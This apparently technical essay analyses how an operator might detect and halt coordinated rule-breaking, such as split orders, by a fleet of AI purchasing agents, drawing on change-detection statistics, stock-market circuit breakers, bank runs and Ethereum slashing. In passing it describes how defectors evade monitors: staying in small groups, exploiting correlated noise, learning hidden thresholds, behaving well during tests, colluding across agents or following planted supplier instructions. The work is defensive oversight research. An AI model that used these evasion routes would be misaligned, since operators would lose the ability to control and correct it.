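Defectors are easier to detect in a smaller fleet. In Chan's simulations with N = 100, the corresponding mixture rule took 26.8 periods to detect one defector, 6.4 to detect ten and 1.1 to detect all hundred. Total defection before detection, measured as defectors multiplied by periods, rose from about 27 agent-periods to 110, so a hundred times as many defectors produced about four times as much defection. In the fleet of 10,000, a hundred defectors accumulated 450 agent-periods, because the far larger number of honest agents made them harder to detect.

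It also matters how much the operator assumes about the defection. If each agent might change by any amount in any direction, then according to Halme and Koivunen no rule can keep the worst-case delay, multiplied by the information gained per period, much below

$$\log\gamma+\frac{N}{2}\log\log\gamma$$

For 100 streams and γ = 5,000, the first term is 8.5 and the second is 107. The formula is an approximation for very long false-alarm intervals, so the exact figures mean little, but they show how much preparing for every possibility can add.

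Wang and Mei (2015), in *Large-Scale Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection via Shrinkage Post-Change Estimation*, argue that this problem is why many classical methods perform poorly with hundreds of streams. They propose that the operator choose in advance the smallest change worth catching in any one stream, and treat smaller estimated changes as zero. In the purchasing fleet, that might mean ignoring agents with one suspicious pair a month.

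That choice backfires if every agent defects a little. Halme and Koivunen compared six rules on 100 streams, holding the total evidence constant but spreading it over 1, 25, 50 or 100 of them. Chan's rule was among the fastest when few streams changed. As more streams changed, a rule based on the James–Stein estimator, which pulls all the estimates towards a common value, became more competitive. The reviewers suggest running one rule of each kind in parallel. For an operator, that is probably better than guessing how many agents will defect and how much each will take.

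### Why the plain total makes large groups look harmless

With n defectors among N independent agents, the plain total shifts by δ = nμ/√N standard deviations. Putting δ in place of μ in the classical formula for a single stream gives

$$D\approx\frac{2\log\gamma}{\delta^2}=\frac{2N\log\gamma}{n^2\mu^2}$$

and a total take of nD ≈ 2N log γ/(nμ²), which falls as n rises. A hundred defectors would take about 1,700 agent-periods and two hundred about 850. At roughly 410 defectors the delay reaches its minimum of one period. After that the take rises in proportion to n.

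With very few defectors the formula fails, because it assumes that the delay is much shorter than the false-alarm interval. For a lone defector it gives 170,000 periods, by which time there would have been dozens of false alarms. The table uses a closer approximation, which treats the running total as if it moved continuously. The threshold b solves the first of these equations, and the second then gives the delay:

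$$\gamma=\frac{2}{\delta^2}\left(e^{b}-b-1\right),\qquad D=\frac{2}{\delta^2}\left(e^{-b}+b-1\right)$$

By this calculation, ten defectors accumulate 4,800 agent-periods of defection before the plain total detects them, and a hundred accumulate 1,400. Under the mixture rule, the figures would be 133 and 450. The large group looks less harmful under the plain total only because that rule is so slow to detect the small one. An agent planning to defect under the plain total would therefore do better to keep its group small.

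A sounder way to reduce what large groups take is to shorten the period, since the one-period minimum reflects how often the breaker takes a reading. If orders arrive throughout the day, the operator can update the fleet's total every few minutes. If we treat the total as continuous, a thousand defectors take about 230 agent-periods before the alarm, and all 10,000 take about 32. An operator who runs this fast total alongside the mixture rule would lose the most to mid-sized groups of perhaps a few hundred agents, which would take around 450 agent-periods. Before the alarm, the operator would lose about as much to a defection by the whole fleet as to a defection by one agent.

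### Honest copies also react alike

All of these figures assume independent honest agents, which copies of one model are not. With a correlation ρ between any two agents' scores, the variance of the fleet's total is

$$N\left(1+(N-1)\rho\right)$$

With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is about 1,005 instead of 100. Nobody would notice a correlation this small by comparing two agents. In the purchase log, the standard deviation of the daily count would rise from 14 to about 141. The limit of 242 pairs would then be only 0.3 standard deviations above average, so the alarm would sound about every third day instead of once in two years.

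An operator can restore the false-alarm interval by raising the threshold, but then detection slows down. When N is large, the simple formula for the plain total becomes

$$D\approx\frac{2\rho\log\gamma}{f^2\mu^2}$$

where f is n/N, the share of the fleet that defects. N has dropped out, so adding more agents no longer averages away the noise. Under the closer approximation, a thousand defectors in the fleet of 10,000 now go unnoticed for about 14 periods instead of one, and a hundred for about 480 instead of 14.

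Defection by the entire fleet would still stand out at ten standard deviations above normal. With ρ = 0.1, it would be 3.2 standard deviations above normal, a level that honest agents would reach by chance about once in 1,300 periods. This is a more serious problem for the self-limiting claim than the arithmetic of n × D, because a fleet whose copies behave very similarly is more likely to defect all at once and also has a noisier pooled total on an ordinary day.

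Correlation between agents' scores hardly weakens the maximum rule, because at ρ = 0.01 the shared part of an agent's score has a standard deviation of only 0.1, against almost 1 for the agent's own variation. It affects the mixture rule more, because a shock that slightly raises every score adds a small amount for each of the 10,000 agents, and these amounts add up.

General theory offers limited help. *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection in Multistream Data* (Tartakovsky, 2018) proves that certain mixture rules are close to the best possible even when streams depend on one another, provided that false alarms are rare enough. But computing the pooled statistic is "problematic" for dependent streams and manageable for independent ones. Halme and Koivunen mention whitening, a transformation that turns correlated normal data into independent data. To use it, the operator needs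 to know or accurately estimate how honest agents' scores vary together.

### Separating defection from a busy day

When every pair of agents has the same correlation, whitening does little more than subtract most of the fleet's average from each agent's score. If a supplier stops selling large boxes and all the agents order twice, the average rises and the subtraction removes most of the increase. A small group of defectors still stands out from the rest of the fleet.

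However, the defectors also raise the average. With f as the share that defects, the evidence left after whitening is roughly proportional to

$$n(1-f)$$

The evidence of defection is greatest when half the fleet defects, and shrinks as the remaining agents join in. If all 10,000 agents defect by the same amount, the only evidence left is that such a large shared movement is unusual. With ρ = 0.01, this is as much evidence as 99 independent agents would provide. An operator who subtracts the whole fleet average loses even that evidence, because defection by every copy looks exactly like a common shock.

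It is safer to subtract shocks that the operator can measure outside the fleet, such as stock shortages, price changes and the end of the budget year. If these explain 90% of the shared variation, ρ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the noise in the total falls from ten times the independent level to about 3.3 times. The operator still has to confirm, without asking the agents, that a shortage occurred.

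Comparing agents with a group running a different model can remove the effect of unrecorded shocks. Suppose the company moves 1,000 of its 10,000 agents to a different model and monitors the difference between the two groups' average scores. If both groups react equally to shortages, that reaction cancels out. The standard deviation of the remaining noise is about 0.033, compared with 0.1 for a single group's average at ρ = 0.01. In the simple delay formula, delay is proportional to the square of the noise, so it falls to about a ninth. But the two models may behave differently even when both are honest, so the operator needs a record of their normal difference. The defection also cancels out if a supplier's web page persuades both models to split orders. Capable models from different companies failed together in simulated markets, which suggests that this could happen.

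The best remedy may be to count split requests instead, such as two orders of €750 that together make up one €1,500 request. Honest agents often order twice in a day, but they have much less reason to split a request this way. Suppose only 1 honest agent in 10,000 does so by mistake on a given day. The fleet then produces one such case a day, and if the mistakes are independent, an alarm set at seven cases would go off falsely about once in 33 years. Ten agents that each split a request every day would set it off on the first day, whereas the original count had to rise by 42 before it passed its limit.

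In Chan's terms, this raises μ. The classical delay varies with 1/μ², so doubling the shift per agent shortens it as much as quadrupling the number of defectors. Common shocks also matter less, because a shortage of large boxes gives nobody a reason to split a single request. But the count covers only one way of breaking the rule. If agents find another, such as asking a neighbouring site's agent to order half, the count stays at one a day while unapproved spending continues. An operator would therefore also want to monitor a broad total, with a threshold high enough to allow for shared reactions.

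### Finding out which agents are defecting

After a pooled alarm, the operator still has to identify the defectors. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that limiting false accusations can require more evidence than raising a general alarm.

In Chan's fleet, the mixture rule raises the alarm after 4.5 periods on average when a hundred agents defect, but identifying the defectors takes much longer. Suppose the operator wants a list that contains 95 of the hundred and no more than about ten honest agents. Only about 1 in 1,000 honest agents can be on it, so the limit has to be z = 3.09. For 95% of defectors to exceed that limit, their average z has to reach about 4.7, which takes 22 periods even if the operator knows when the defection began. Until then, the breaker can either restrict every agent, including the 9,900 honest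 ones, or let the defection continue.

The false discovery rate is the share of accusations that are false. Halme and Koivunen explain the problem with requiring it to stay below, say, 5% forever. If no agent ever defects, every accusation is false, so the probability of ever accusing anyone would also have to stay below 5%. The available rules achieve this by raising their thresholds over time, which makes them slow to detect a defection that starts late. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a criterion that allows more errors the longer the monitoring runs.

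*Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) sets separate limits on the false-alarm rate and the probability of identifying the wrong stream. It assumes that only one stream has changed, so it is better suited to finding a single faulty agent than to detecting mass defection.

Inspecting an agent closely, for instance by reading its whole record of reasoning and messages, may take too many resources to do for every agent. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for an overseer who can observe only one stream at a time. The overseer runs a CUSUM on one agent until the total reaches the alarm threshold or returns to zero. If it returns to zero, the overseer moves on to the next agent. An overseer who picks at random from 10,000 agents comes across a defector about once in a hundred visits if 100 are defecting, and about once in ten if 1,000 are.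 Detection therefore speeds up in proportion to the number of defectors, even though the overseer never computes a pooled statistic. When the overseer can watch several agents at once, it makes sense to choose those with the highest totals. One refinement adds a small constant to every unwatched agent's total each period, so that the overseer doesn't watch the same few suspects for too long.

### When nobody sees the whole fleet

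Now suppose the 10,000 agents belong to 100 teams of 100, each with its own breaker. In Chan's two sets of simulations, if a hundred agents defect, one in each team, an average team takes 26.8 periods to detect its defector, while a single breaker for the whole fleet takes 4.5. Defection therefore goes undetected for a total of 2,680 agent-periods instead of 450. With a thousand defectors, ten to a team, the total is 6,400 instead of 1,000. If every agent defects, there is almost no difference, because all the agents in each team change at once.

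The separate breakers also produce more false alarms. Each gives one about every 5,000 periods, so with 100 breakers the company gets one about every 50 periods. To bring the company back to one every 5,000 periods, each team's breaker would have to average 500,000 periods between false alarms. By the classical formula, this stricter setting adds 2 log 100, or about nine periods, to the time needed to catch a lone defector.

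Giving each team its own breaker can also speed up detection. If all hundred defectors are in the same team, that team's breaker detects them in 1.1 periods, compared with 4.5 for the fleet-wide one. It is worth having both, because a cause that affects one site or one shared file would show up first in a local count, while a cause that affects a few agents everywhere would show up first in the total.

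Companies that won't show each other their purchase logs could still share a CUSUM score computed from them. In a rule by Yajun Mei, each stream keeps its own CUSUM and a central monitor adds them up, so most of the computing stays local. Chan simulated this rule with 10,000 streams. Detection took 246.5 periods when one stream had changed, 12.0 when 100 had, and 1.0 when all of them had. Chan's modified version, which gives low scores less weight before adding them, took 39.7, 8.8 and 2.0. According to Halme and Koivunen, streams can also transmit only when they have informative data, with only a minor loss of performance even under fairly strict limits on communication.

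These rules would let companies pool weak evidence, such as the traces that planted instructions leave as they move from firm to firm. But summing more streams reduces the noise only if the agents' honest behaviour is reasonably independent across streams. If ten companies run the same model, their agents may all switch supplier on the same afternoon, and the combined total then has the problem described above on a larger scale.

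Some misbehaviour doesn't appear in counts of individual actions, even when companies share those counts widely. One purchasing agent might propose a split, a second might approve it and a third might place the orders, each within its own permissions. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that checks on individual agents or inputs miss such cases because they don't track how the agents depend on each other. Their system represents agents and tools as points in a network, and messages and tool calls as links between them. A monitoring agent built on a language model then looks for suspicious points, links and paths. In two case studies, an email assistant and Microsoft's multi-agent system Magentic-One, the system found hidden problems including unauthorised tool use and collusion between agents.

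Two case studies aren't enough to establish a false-alarm interval or how detection time varies with n. The design also depends on the monitoring agent being trustworthy, which is doubtful if that agent runs on the same model as the fleet.

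## Halting everything at a fixed threshold: evidence from markets and funds

When a pooled statistic crosses its threshold, the operator usually can't yet tell which agents are defecting, so the simplest response is to stop them all. US stock exchanges have had such a rule since 1988, and banks and investment funds have applied similar rules to withdrawals. A fleet operator can learn from their experience because people change their behaviour when they expect a halt, and because regulators have set the threshold both too low and too high.

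### How a US market halt works

The US rule uses the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large companies. The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, gives three thresholds, each a percentage fall from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading across the market for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time halts trading for the rest of the day.

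A computer system compares the index with these levels every second. When the index crosses one of them, the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. After 15 minutes, each stock's main exchange holds an auction that sets a single price for the waiting orders. The other exchanges resume trading the stock once it has reopened there. The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, so after a 7% halt the index's loss can grow to 13% before the rule stops trading again.

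Each stock also has its own breaker, called a price band. For most stocks, the exchanges block trades more than 5%, 10% or 20% above or below the stock's average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for at least five minutes. Under the SEC's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, the pause continues until the main exchange reopens the stock, even if that takes more than ten minutes.

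A price band blocks only extreme trades, whereas a market-wide halt stops all trading. A similar rule for the purchasing fleet would hold any second order that takes an agent past €1,000 with one supplier in a day. This would block split orders and let other purchases continue, but about 200 honest orders a day would have to wait for approval.

Bands don't have to trigger a pause. US exchanges plan to start trading overnight on 6 December 2026, and the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets overnight bands of 20% with no automatic pause. The main exchange can still halt a stock, which then stays closed for the rest of the night. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), which proposed the bands on behalf of the exchanges, acknowledges that the bands may keep prices from adjusting fully to news. The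 exchanges accept this because so few people trade at night that an investor could otherwise buy or sell at an absurd price.

### Thresholds that were too low, then too high

US stock exchanges introduced the first halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in a day. They set the levels in index points instead of percentages, so that a fall of 250 points, about 12% at the time, would stop trading for an hour. By 1997 the exchanges had raised the first level to 350 points, but share prices had risen much faster. When the rule first halted trading, on 27 October 1997, the Dow had fallen only 4.54%. SEC staff later counted 11 earlier days since 1945 with a fall that large.

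Trading resumed after half an hour. Within 24 minutes the Dow had lost another 200 points and reached the second level, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), an official review by the exchanges and their advisers, describes a common view that people may have hurried to sell because the two levels were close together and the second meant closing early.

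The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first level at 10%. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, without triggering the market-wide halt. The present levels, set in 2012, are a compromise between those two failures.

The purchasing fleet's limit of 242 order pairs has the same weakness as the 350 points. If the company adds 2,000 agents, honest agents alone will produce about 240 pairs a day, and the breaker will stop the fleet on more than 40% of days. The exchanges now recalculate their levels every day. An operator should recalculate its limit at least whenever the fleet's size, model or instructions change.

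### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 rule first halted trading during the market falls at the start of the covid-19 pandemic. The index reached the 7% level four times in eight trading days.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
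| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts stopped trading in all shares in time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A small amount of trading continued in connected markets. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts began. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the index, staff learned of each halt from a conference call and stopped trading manually. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded.

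It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group thought they had, because quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rule permanent, calls the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Prices are also usually most volatile at the opening and become steadier during the morning even without a halt. The SEC agreed that the halts caused no apparent harm.

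*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group over the same period. Just after trading reopened, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and the paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. DerivSource reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. The federation's members run the halts, so its findings deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the extra purchases found in the independent analysis.

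### China's breaker lasted four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. MIT Sloan reports that the breaker tripped on two of its first four days and that the authorities quickly abolished it.

Wang, Kim and colleagues examine the two days, 4 and 7 January, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. On both, the index fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour in total.

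Critics in China blamed the low first level and the small gap between the levels. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to do so before the index fell another two percentage points, when trading would stop until the next morning. In the US, the gap is six points and the second halt lasts 15 minutes. But Chinese shares might have fallen just as far that week without a breaker, and two days of trading are too few to tell.

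### The rush to act before a halt

Economists call this possible rush to sell before a halt the magnet effect. Suppose a trader plans to sell in the afternoon, but by eleven o'clock the index is already down 6%. If the market halts, the trader may not be able to sell, so it is safer to sell now. When many traders reason this way, their selling triggers the halt they feared.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, presented an early mathematical model in which traders who expect a halt trade earlier than they otherwise would. This can make prices more volatile and the fall steeper. He also found that when a halt covers only the larger of two markets, trading moves to the smaller one. An AI purchasing agent whose account is about to freeze might similarly switch to a company credit card, if it has access to one.

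*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree and optimists borrow from pessimists to buy shares. Borrowers can't sell during a halt if bad news arrives, so holding shares with borrowed money becomes too risky, and the optimists have to reduce their holdings before the halt begins. At the trigger, the price has to fall to what the pessimists will pay. As the market approaches that point, volatility and trading increase sharply and a halt becomes more likely. The paper's market data supported these predictions.

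The model doesn't imply that halts are always harmful. Their effect on investors' welfare depends on why investors trade, according to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt does more harm if investors are trading to share risk than if they are speculating irrationally.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% before turning back, and on 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% trigger. These near misses count against a strong magnet effect. The group also argued that the index kept falling after the 7% halts and settled at levels unrelated to the triggers. That is weaker evidence, because a magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall before a halt, not where they settle afterwards. On 16 March, the index was down 7% one second after the opening, which left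 no time for a rush to sell before the halt.

Both findings could be right. People lose little if they fail to sell before a 15-minute halt, so they have little reason to hurry. They have much more reason to hurry when a halt would close the market for the day, as happened in 1997 and 2016. No US market has approached the 20% level since 2012, and the group drew no conclusion about it.

Basing the halt on volatility instead of the price level might also help. This weakens the magnet effect in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

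### When the trigger counts withdrawals

A bank run resembles mass defection more than a falling index does, because the danger comes from how many people withdraw money. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) is the standard account of why bank runs happen and how halting withdrawals can prevent them. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter argue in *Circuit breakers and market runs* (2024) that similar runs can happen in share markets.

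Suppose 100 people each deposit €100 in a bank. The bank lends out the money, which grows by 50% if the loans run to the end but doesn't grow if the bank calls them in early. The bank promises €110 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need their money early withdraw, the bank pays out €2,750. The remaining €7,250 grows to €10,875, and each of the other 75 depositors gets €145, which is more than the €110 they would have received by withdrawing early.

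But if all 100 withdraw early, the bank owes €11,000 and has only €10,000. The last nine people in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw should therefore hurry to the bank, even if they don't need the money.

Now let the bank announce that it will suspend convertibility, which means refusing further early withdrawals, after the first 25. Those who wait will get €145 each whatever the others do, so they have no reason to run and the bank may never have to suspend anything. The exact limit isn't critical. If the bank pays f of the depositors a multiple r of their deposit early and the loans grow by a factor R, waiting pays more than withdrawing as long as

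$$\frac{(1-rf)\,R}{1-f}>r$$

With r = 1.1 and R = 1.5, any limit up to 72 withdrawals prevents the run. The limit works less well when the bank doesn't know how many people really need their money. If the bank stops after 25 withdrawals and 40 people need their money, 15 of them go without. Diamond and Dybvig argue that deposit insurance is better in that case.

From 2016, US money-market funds, which companies use much like bank accounts, could restrict withdrawals at a fixed threshold. If the assets a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total, its board could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2% or close a "gate", stopping withdrawals for up to ten business days. Investors could see the percentage on the fund's website every day.

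In March 2020, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in the funds most exposed to this rule. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021) found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that withdrawals were larger from funds closer to the rule's 30% threshold. They conclude that the gates may have made the run worse, although no fund imposed one. This is uncertain because funds with little cash would worry investors even without a gate.

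Diamond and Dybvig's suspension works because those who wait can count on a better payment. Under the gates, investors who waited had no such assurance and risked being locked in while others got out. In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and instead required certain funds to charge a fee when withdrawals on one day exceed 5% of assets, unless the cost to the fund is trivial. Everyone who withdraws that day pays the fee, so withdrawing earlier in the day gives no advantage.

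A similar guarantee could help when AI agents defect because they are competing for a limited resource. Suppose purchasing agents split orders in December to get parts for their own sites before a shared budget runs out. If the company reserves a fixed amount for each site, an agent no longer gains by ordering first. But this would not stop agents that split orders merely to avoid waiting for approval.

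### A defecting agent may not mind the halt

A market halt gives shareholders, who lose money when prices fall, time to reconsider or find buyers. The purchasing agents lose nothing when the number of split orders rises, and a fifteen-minute halt doesn't let them reconsider, because they aren't running during it and restart with the same weights and unfinished orders. The fleet's operator should therefore judge a halt by whether it stops the spending. The technical record of March 2020 is more relevant to that than the dispute over whether markets became calmer.

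An agent's response to a possible halt depends on what its training has made it pursue. If it has no stake in what happens after its current step, the prospect of a halt will not deter or hurry it. An agent that pursues task completion may treat a halt as an obstacle and place its orders early, as a trader would. Even an honest agent that planned to order gloves tomorrow might order them today, alongside another order from the same supplier, and so produce a pair of orders without breaking any rule.

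Such a rush could trip the breaker by itself. Say the agents can see the running count, and each additional pair leads other agents to bring forward enough orders to create k more pairs on average. With k below 1, an initial excess of m pairs then grows to

$$\frac{m}{1-k}$$

With k = 0.5, a chance excess of 22 pairs becomes 44 and takes the count past 242. An excess of 22 occurs on about one day in sixteen, but the breaker should trip by chance only once in two years. No experiment has measured k for AI agents, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

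### Whether to publish the threshold

Traders can see both the threshold and the current reading, since anyone can look up the S&P 500. A fleet's operator can hide the current count. The rush just described requires agents to see how close the count is to the threshold, so hiding the count prevents it even if every agent knows what the threshold is.

Hiding the limit is meant to stop agents that plan a defection from using it to decide how many of them can act safely each day. But they may learn it from previous halts, or find it in the code or documents they work with. It is safer to choose the limit at random each day. If the operator draws it from between 235 and 249 instead of fixing it at 242, no group can be sure of staying just below it. False alarms then occur about once every 17 months instead of once every two years, assuming that honest agents act independently.

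There are good reasons to publish the rest of the rule. The MWCB Working Group reports that after 9 March some participants doubted the wisdom of halting so early in the day, but they came to value the rule's certainty and simplicity as they gained experience of it. Site managers similarly need to know what will stop, for how long and whom to call about an urgent order. An agent also can't take a possible halt into account if it doesn't know the breaker exists.

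### What a false halt costs

A false halt stops 10,000 honest agents, and the company pays for late deliveries and idle staff. Raising the threshold makes false halts rarer but lengthens the detection delay. By the classical formula for that delay, the defectors together take (2g/μ²) log γ before the alarm, where g is each one's gain per hour, μ the shift in its score and γ the false-alarm interval in hours. If a false halt costs C and real defection begins λ times an hour, the expected cost per hour is

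$$\frac{C}{\gamma}+\lambda\,\frac{2g}{\mu^2}\log\gamma$$

which is lowest when

$$\gamma=\frac{C\mu^2}{2g\lambda}$$

The loss during the response time doesn't depend on γ, so it doesn't affect the best setting. Suppose a false halt costs €20,000, a defector takes €150 an hour, μ is 0.65 and mass defection occurs once in 5,000 hours. The best interval between false alarms is then about 140,000 hours. With an interval of 5,000 hours, half of all alarms would be false, and the company would lose an average of €20,000 to false halts for each real defection. With the longer interval, about one alarm in 29 would be false and that average would fall to about €700, while the defectors would take only €2,400 more before the alarm.

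This result supports waiting for more evidence before halting, but it assumes that honest agents act independently. When they react alike, each extra hour between false alarms delays detection by more. With the earlier correlation of 0.01 between any two agents, the operator would need to raise the limit from 242 to about 620 to return to one false alarm in two years. Two hundred agents could then each split an order every day for about 19 days, on average, before triggering the alarm.

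In that case it may be better to make each halt less disruptive. For example, the company could stop only second orders to the same supplier and let most purchases go ahead. It could then set a lower limit and tolerate more false alarms. The market-wide halt stops all trading because regulators worry about all shares falling together, but a purchasing fleet can defect in one narrow way while doing everything else properly.

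### Tripping the breaker on purpose

A breaker that stops the whole fleet also lets outsiders stop the fleet. A rival that wants the company to miss a deadline can trip the breaker without hacking anything, by getting a few dozen honest agents to order twice. A supplier could do this by selling a popular item only in half-size boxes for a day, or by offering a discount on a second order.

Exchanges chose a broad index of 500 companies partly because it is much harder to move than the price of a single traded product, which can jump for reasons unrelated to the market. The MWCB Working Group had considered using one such product, such as SPY, a large fund that follows the S&P 500. On 21 December 2020, a burst of orders moved SPY from about $365 to $378.46 and most of the way back in less than a second.

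For the purchasing fleet, the operator could cap how much each supplier adds to the count. If no supplier can add more than ten pairs above its normal number, an outsider has to influence at least five suppliers to push an average day past the limit. The cap also hides real defection that involves only one supplier, so each supplier also needs its own limit, with a halt that covers only its orders, much like the price band for each stock.

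Counting the smaller halts may also make sense. The MWCB Working Group considered whether many single-stock pauses should together halt the market, but at most three S&P 500 stocks had paused before any of the March 2020 halts, so the question remains open. In a fleet, ten suppliers halting at the same time would suggest a common cause and would be harder for one outsider to fake.

The purchase log also needs protection. The MWCB Working Group called the index calculation a single point of failure because one company produced it, using three data centres but no independent backup. Anyone who can alter the purchase log can trip the breaker by adding invented pairs or disable it by deleting real ones. Even a false alarm can help later defectors if the operator responds by raising the limit.

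### When to restart

After a market halt, trading may resume once a set time has passed. This is reasonable in a market because people use the time to read the news and place new orders. The exchanges have since improved the restart by letting index futures reopen five minutes before shares, which gives traders a reference price.

For a fleet, the passage of time isn't a good enough reason to restart. If a supplier's web page caused the defection, it will cause it again until someone removes it. The operator needs to identify the cause, remove it and test the result on part of the fleet. If the cause would still make a share q of agents defect, the probability that at least one of m test agents does so is

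$$1-(1-q)^m$$

The operator needs 44 test agents for a 99% chance of seeing a cause that affects 10% of agents, and 459 for one that affects 1%. The test should count split requests instead of order pairs. The test agents also have to face the same conditions as before. If the defection began because an approver was on holiday, a test after the approver returns is weak evidence about the next holiday. Agents that defect deliberately might also behave well during the test.

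The backlog can cause another false alarm. After an hour's halt, 10,000 agents have orders waiting, and many will place two at once. An exchange avoids a similar problem by collecting the waiting orders in an auction, and the once-a-day rule keeps the market from halting again at the same level. A fleet's operator can release the agents in batches and raise the expected count to allow for the backlog. Switching the breaker off until the backlog clears would be easier but would leave the fleet unprotected while the cause of the first alarm might still be present.

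The operator should also check the rule without waiting for a halt. Under the SEC's 2022 order, the exchanges test the system every year, report within six months of any halt and review the rule after any fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped. For the purchasing fleet, this would mean investigating whether a shortage, a change of instructions or a few dozen dishonest agents caused the count to reach about 230 on a given day.

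## Making the response grow with the number of defectors

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), is the fullest working example of a graded response. It fines each offender more when more of them offend at about the same time. Its designers have also had to decide how to treat honest operators who fail together because they run the same software.

### Ethereum's correlation penalty

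Ethereum runs without a central operator. Programs called validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on which ones belong in the chain. Whoever runs a validator deposits at least 32 ETH, known as its stake. A validator must not contradict itself, for example by proposing two different blocks for the same place in the chain or casting two conflicting votes. Validators sign their messages, so two contradictory ones prove the offence. The network then slashes the validator, taking part of its stake and expelling it.

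A slashed validator pays a small fixed penalty at once. Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, the specification for a recent upgrade, sets it at 1/4,096 of the stake, or about 0.008 ETH for a stake of 32. Before that upgrade it was a full ETH, according to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*. The correlation penalty usually follows 18 days later. If B is the validator's stake, S all the stake that the network slashes within a certain window and T all the stake on the network, the validator loses

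$$\min\left(B,\;\frac{3SB}{T}\right)$$

The window is about 36 days, from 18 days before the validator's own slashing to 18 days after it. The penalty comes late because it depends on how many other validators the network slashes during that window. The multiplier started at 1 and rose in steps while operators got used to the system. Ethereum set it to 3 in the 2022 Bellatrix upgrade, and Electra still uses that value.

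| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Share of its stake each slashed validator loses | Loss from 32 ETH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.006% | 0.018% | 0.006 ETH |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 ETH |

A group's combined loss grows with the square of its size. A group with 1% of all stake loses 3% of its stake, and a group ten times as large loses a hundred times as much ETH.

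Actual slashings have been tiny, and they don't show whether the steep part of the scale deters anyone. Kiln's *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum*, an undated article by a staking company, puts the largest up to then at 75 validators. With 32 ETH each, they would hold 0.006% of the roughly 40 million ETH staked in 2026. eth2book.info's *Slashing* attributes every known slashing but one to an operator running the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps as a backup. In the exception, a validator attacked a service that passes blocks between participants. Until Electra, the network rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole ETH, so a validator with 32 ETH paid none until the slashed share passed 1/96, just over 1%.

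### Accident or attack

One validator that contradicts itself has probably been set up badly, and it can't do much harm. When many do so at once, they may be trying to give the chain two conflicting histories. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it, so two conflicting blocks can both become final only if at least a third of the stake votes for both. With a multiplier of 3, validators lose their entire stake once a third of all stake is involved, which is the minimum this attack needs to succeed.

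The formula doesn't distinguish an attack from a shared accident. In December 2025 a fault in Prysm, one of the programs that operators use to run validators, coincided with up to 29.8% of all stake going offline. If all those validators had signed conflicting votes instead of going offline, each would have lost 89% of its stake. An honest operator with a single validator would have lost that much because thousands of others had chosen the same program.

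Defenders of the penalty reply that operators can choose different software, and the penalty gives them a reason to. An operator with 10% of all stake, or 4 million ETH, on one program loses 30% of it, or 1.2 million ETH, if a bug gets it all slashed. If the operator divides its validators evenly between two programs that fail independently, each failure gets 5% of all stake slashed and costs 15% of 2 million, or 300,000 ETH. Failures happen twice as often, but the expected loss is half as large. Splitting the stake among accounts doesn't help because, as *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* argues, a single large actor will probably repeat its mistakes across all the identities it controls.

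This is a good answer to a large operator but a weaker one to a small operator. A small operator can switch to a less popular program but can't change how many other people use the popular one. In the purchasing fleet, the large operator is the company that put 10,000 agents on one model. Charging a site manager for that decision would make little sense.

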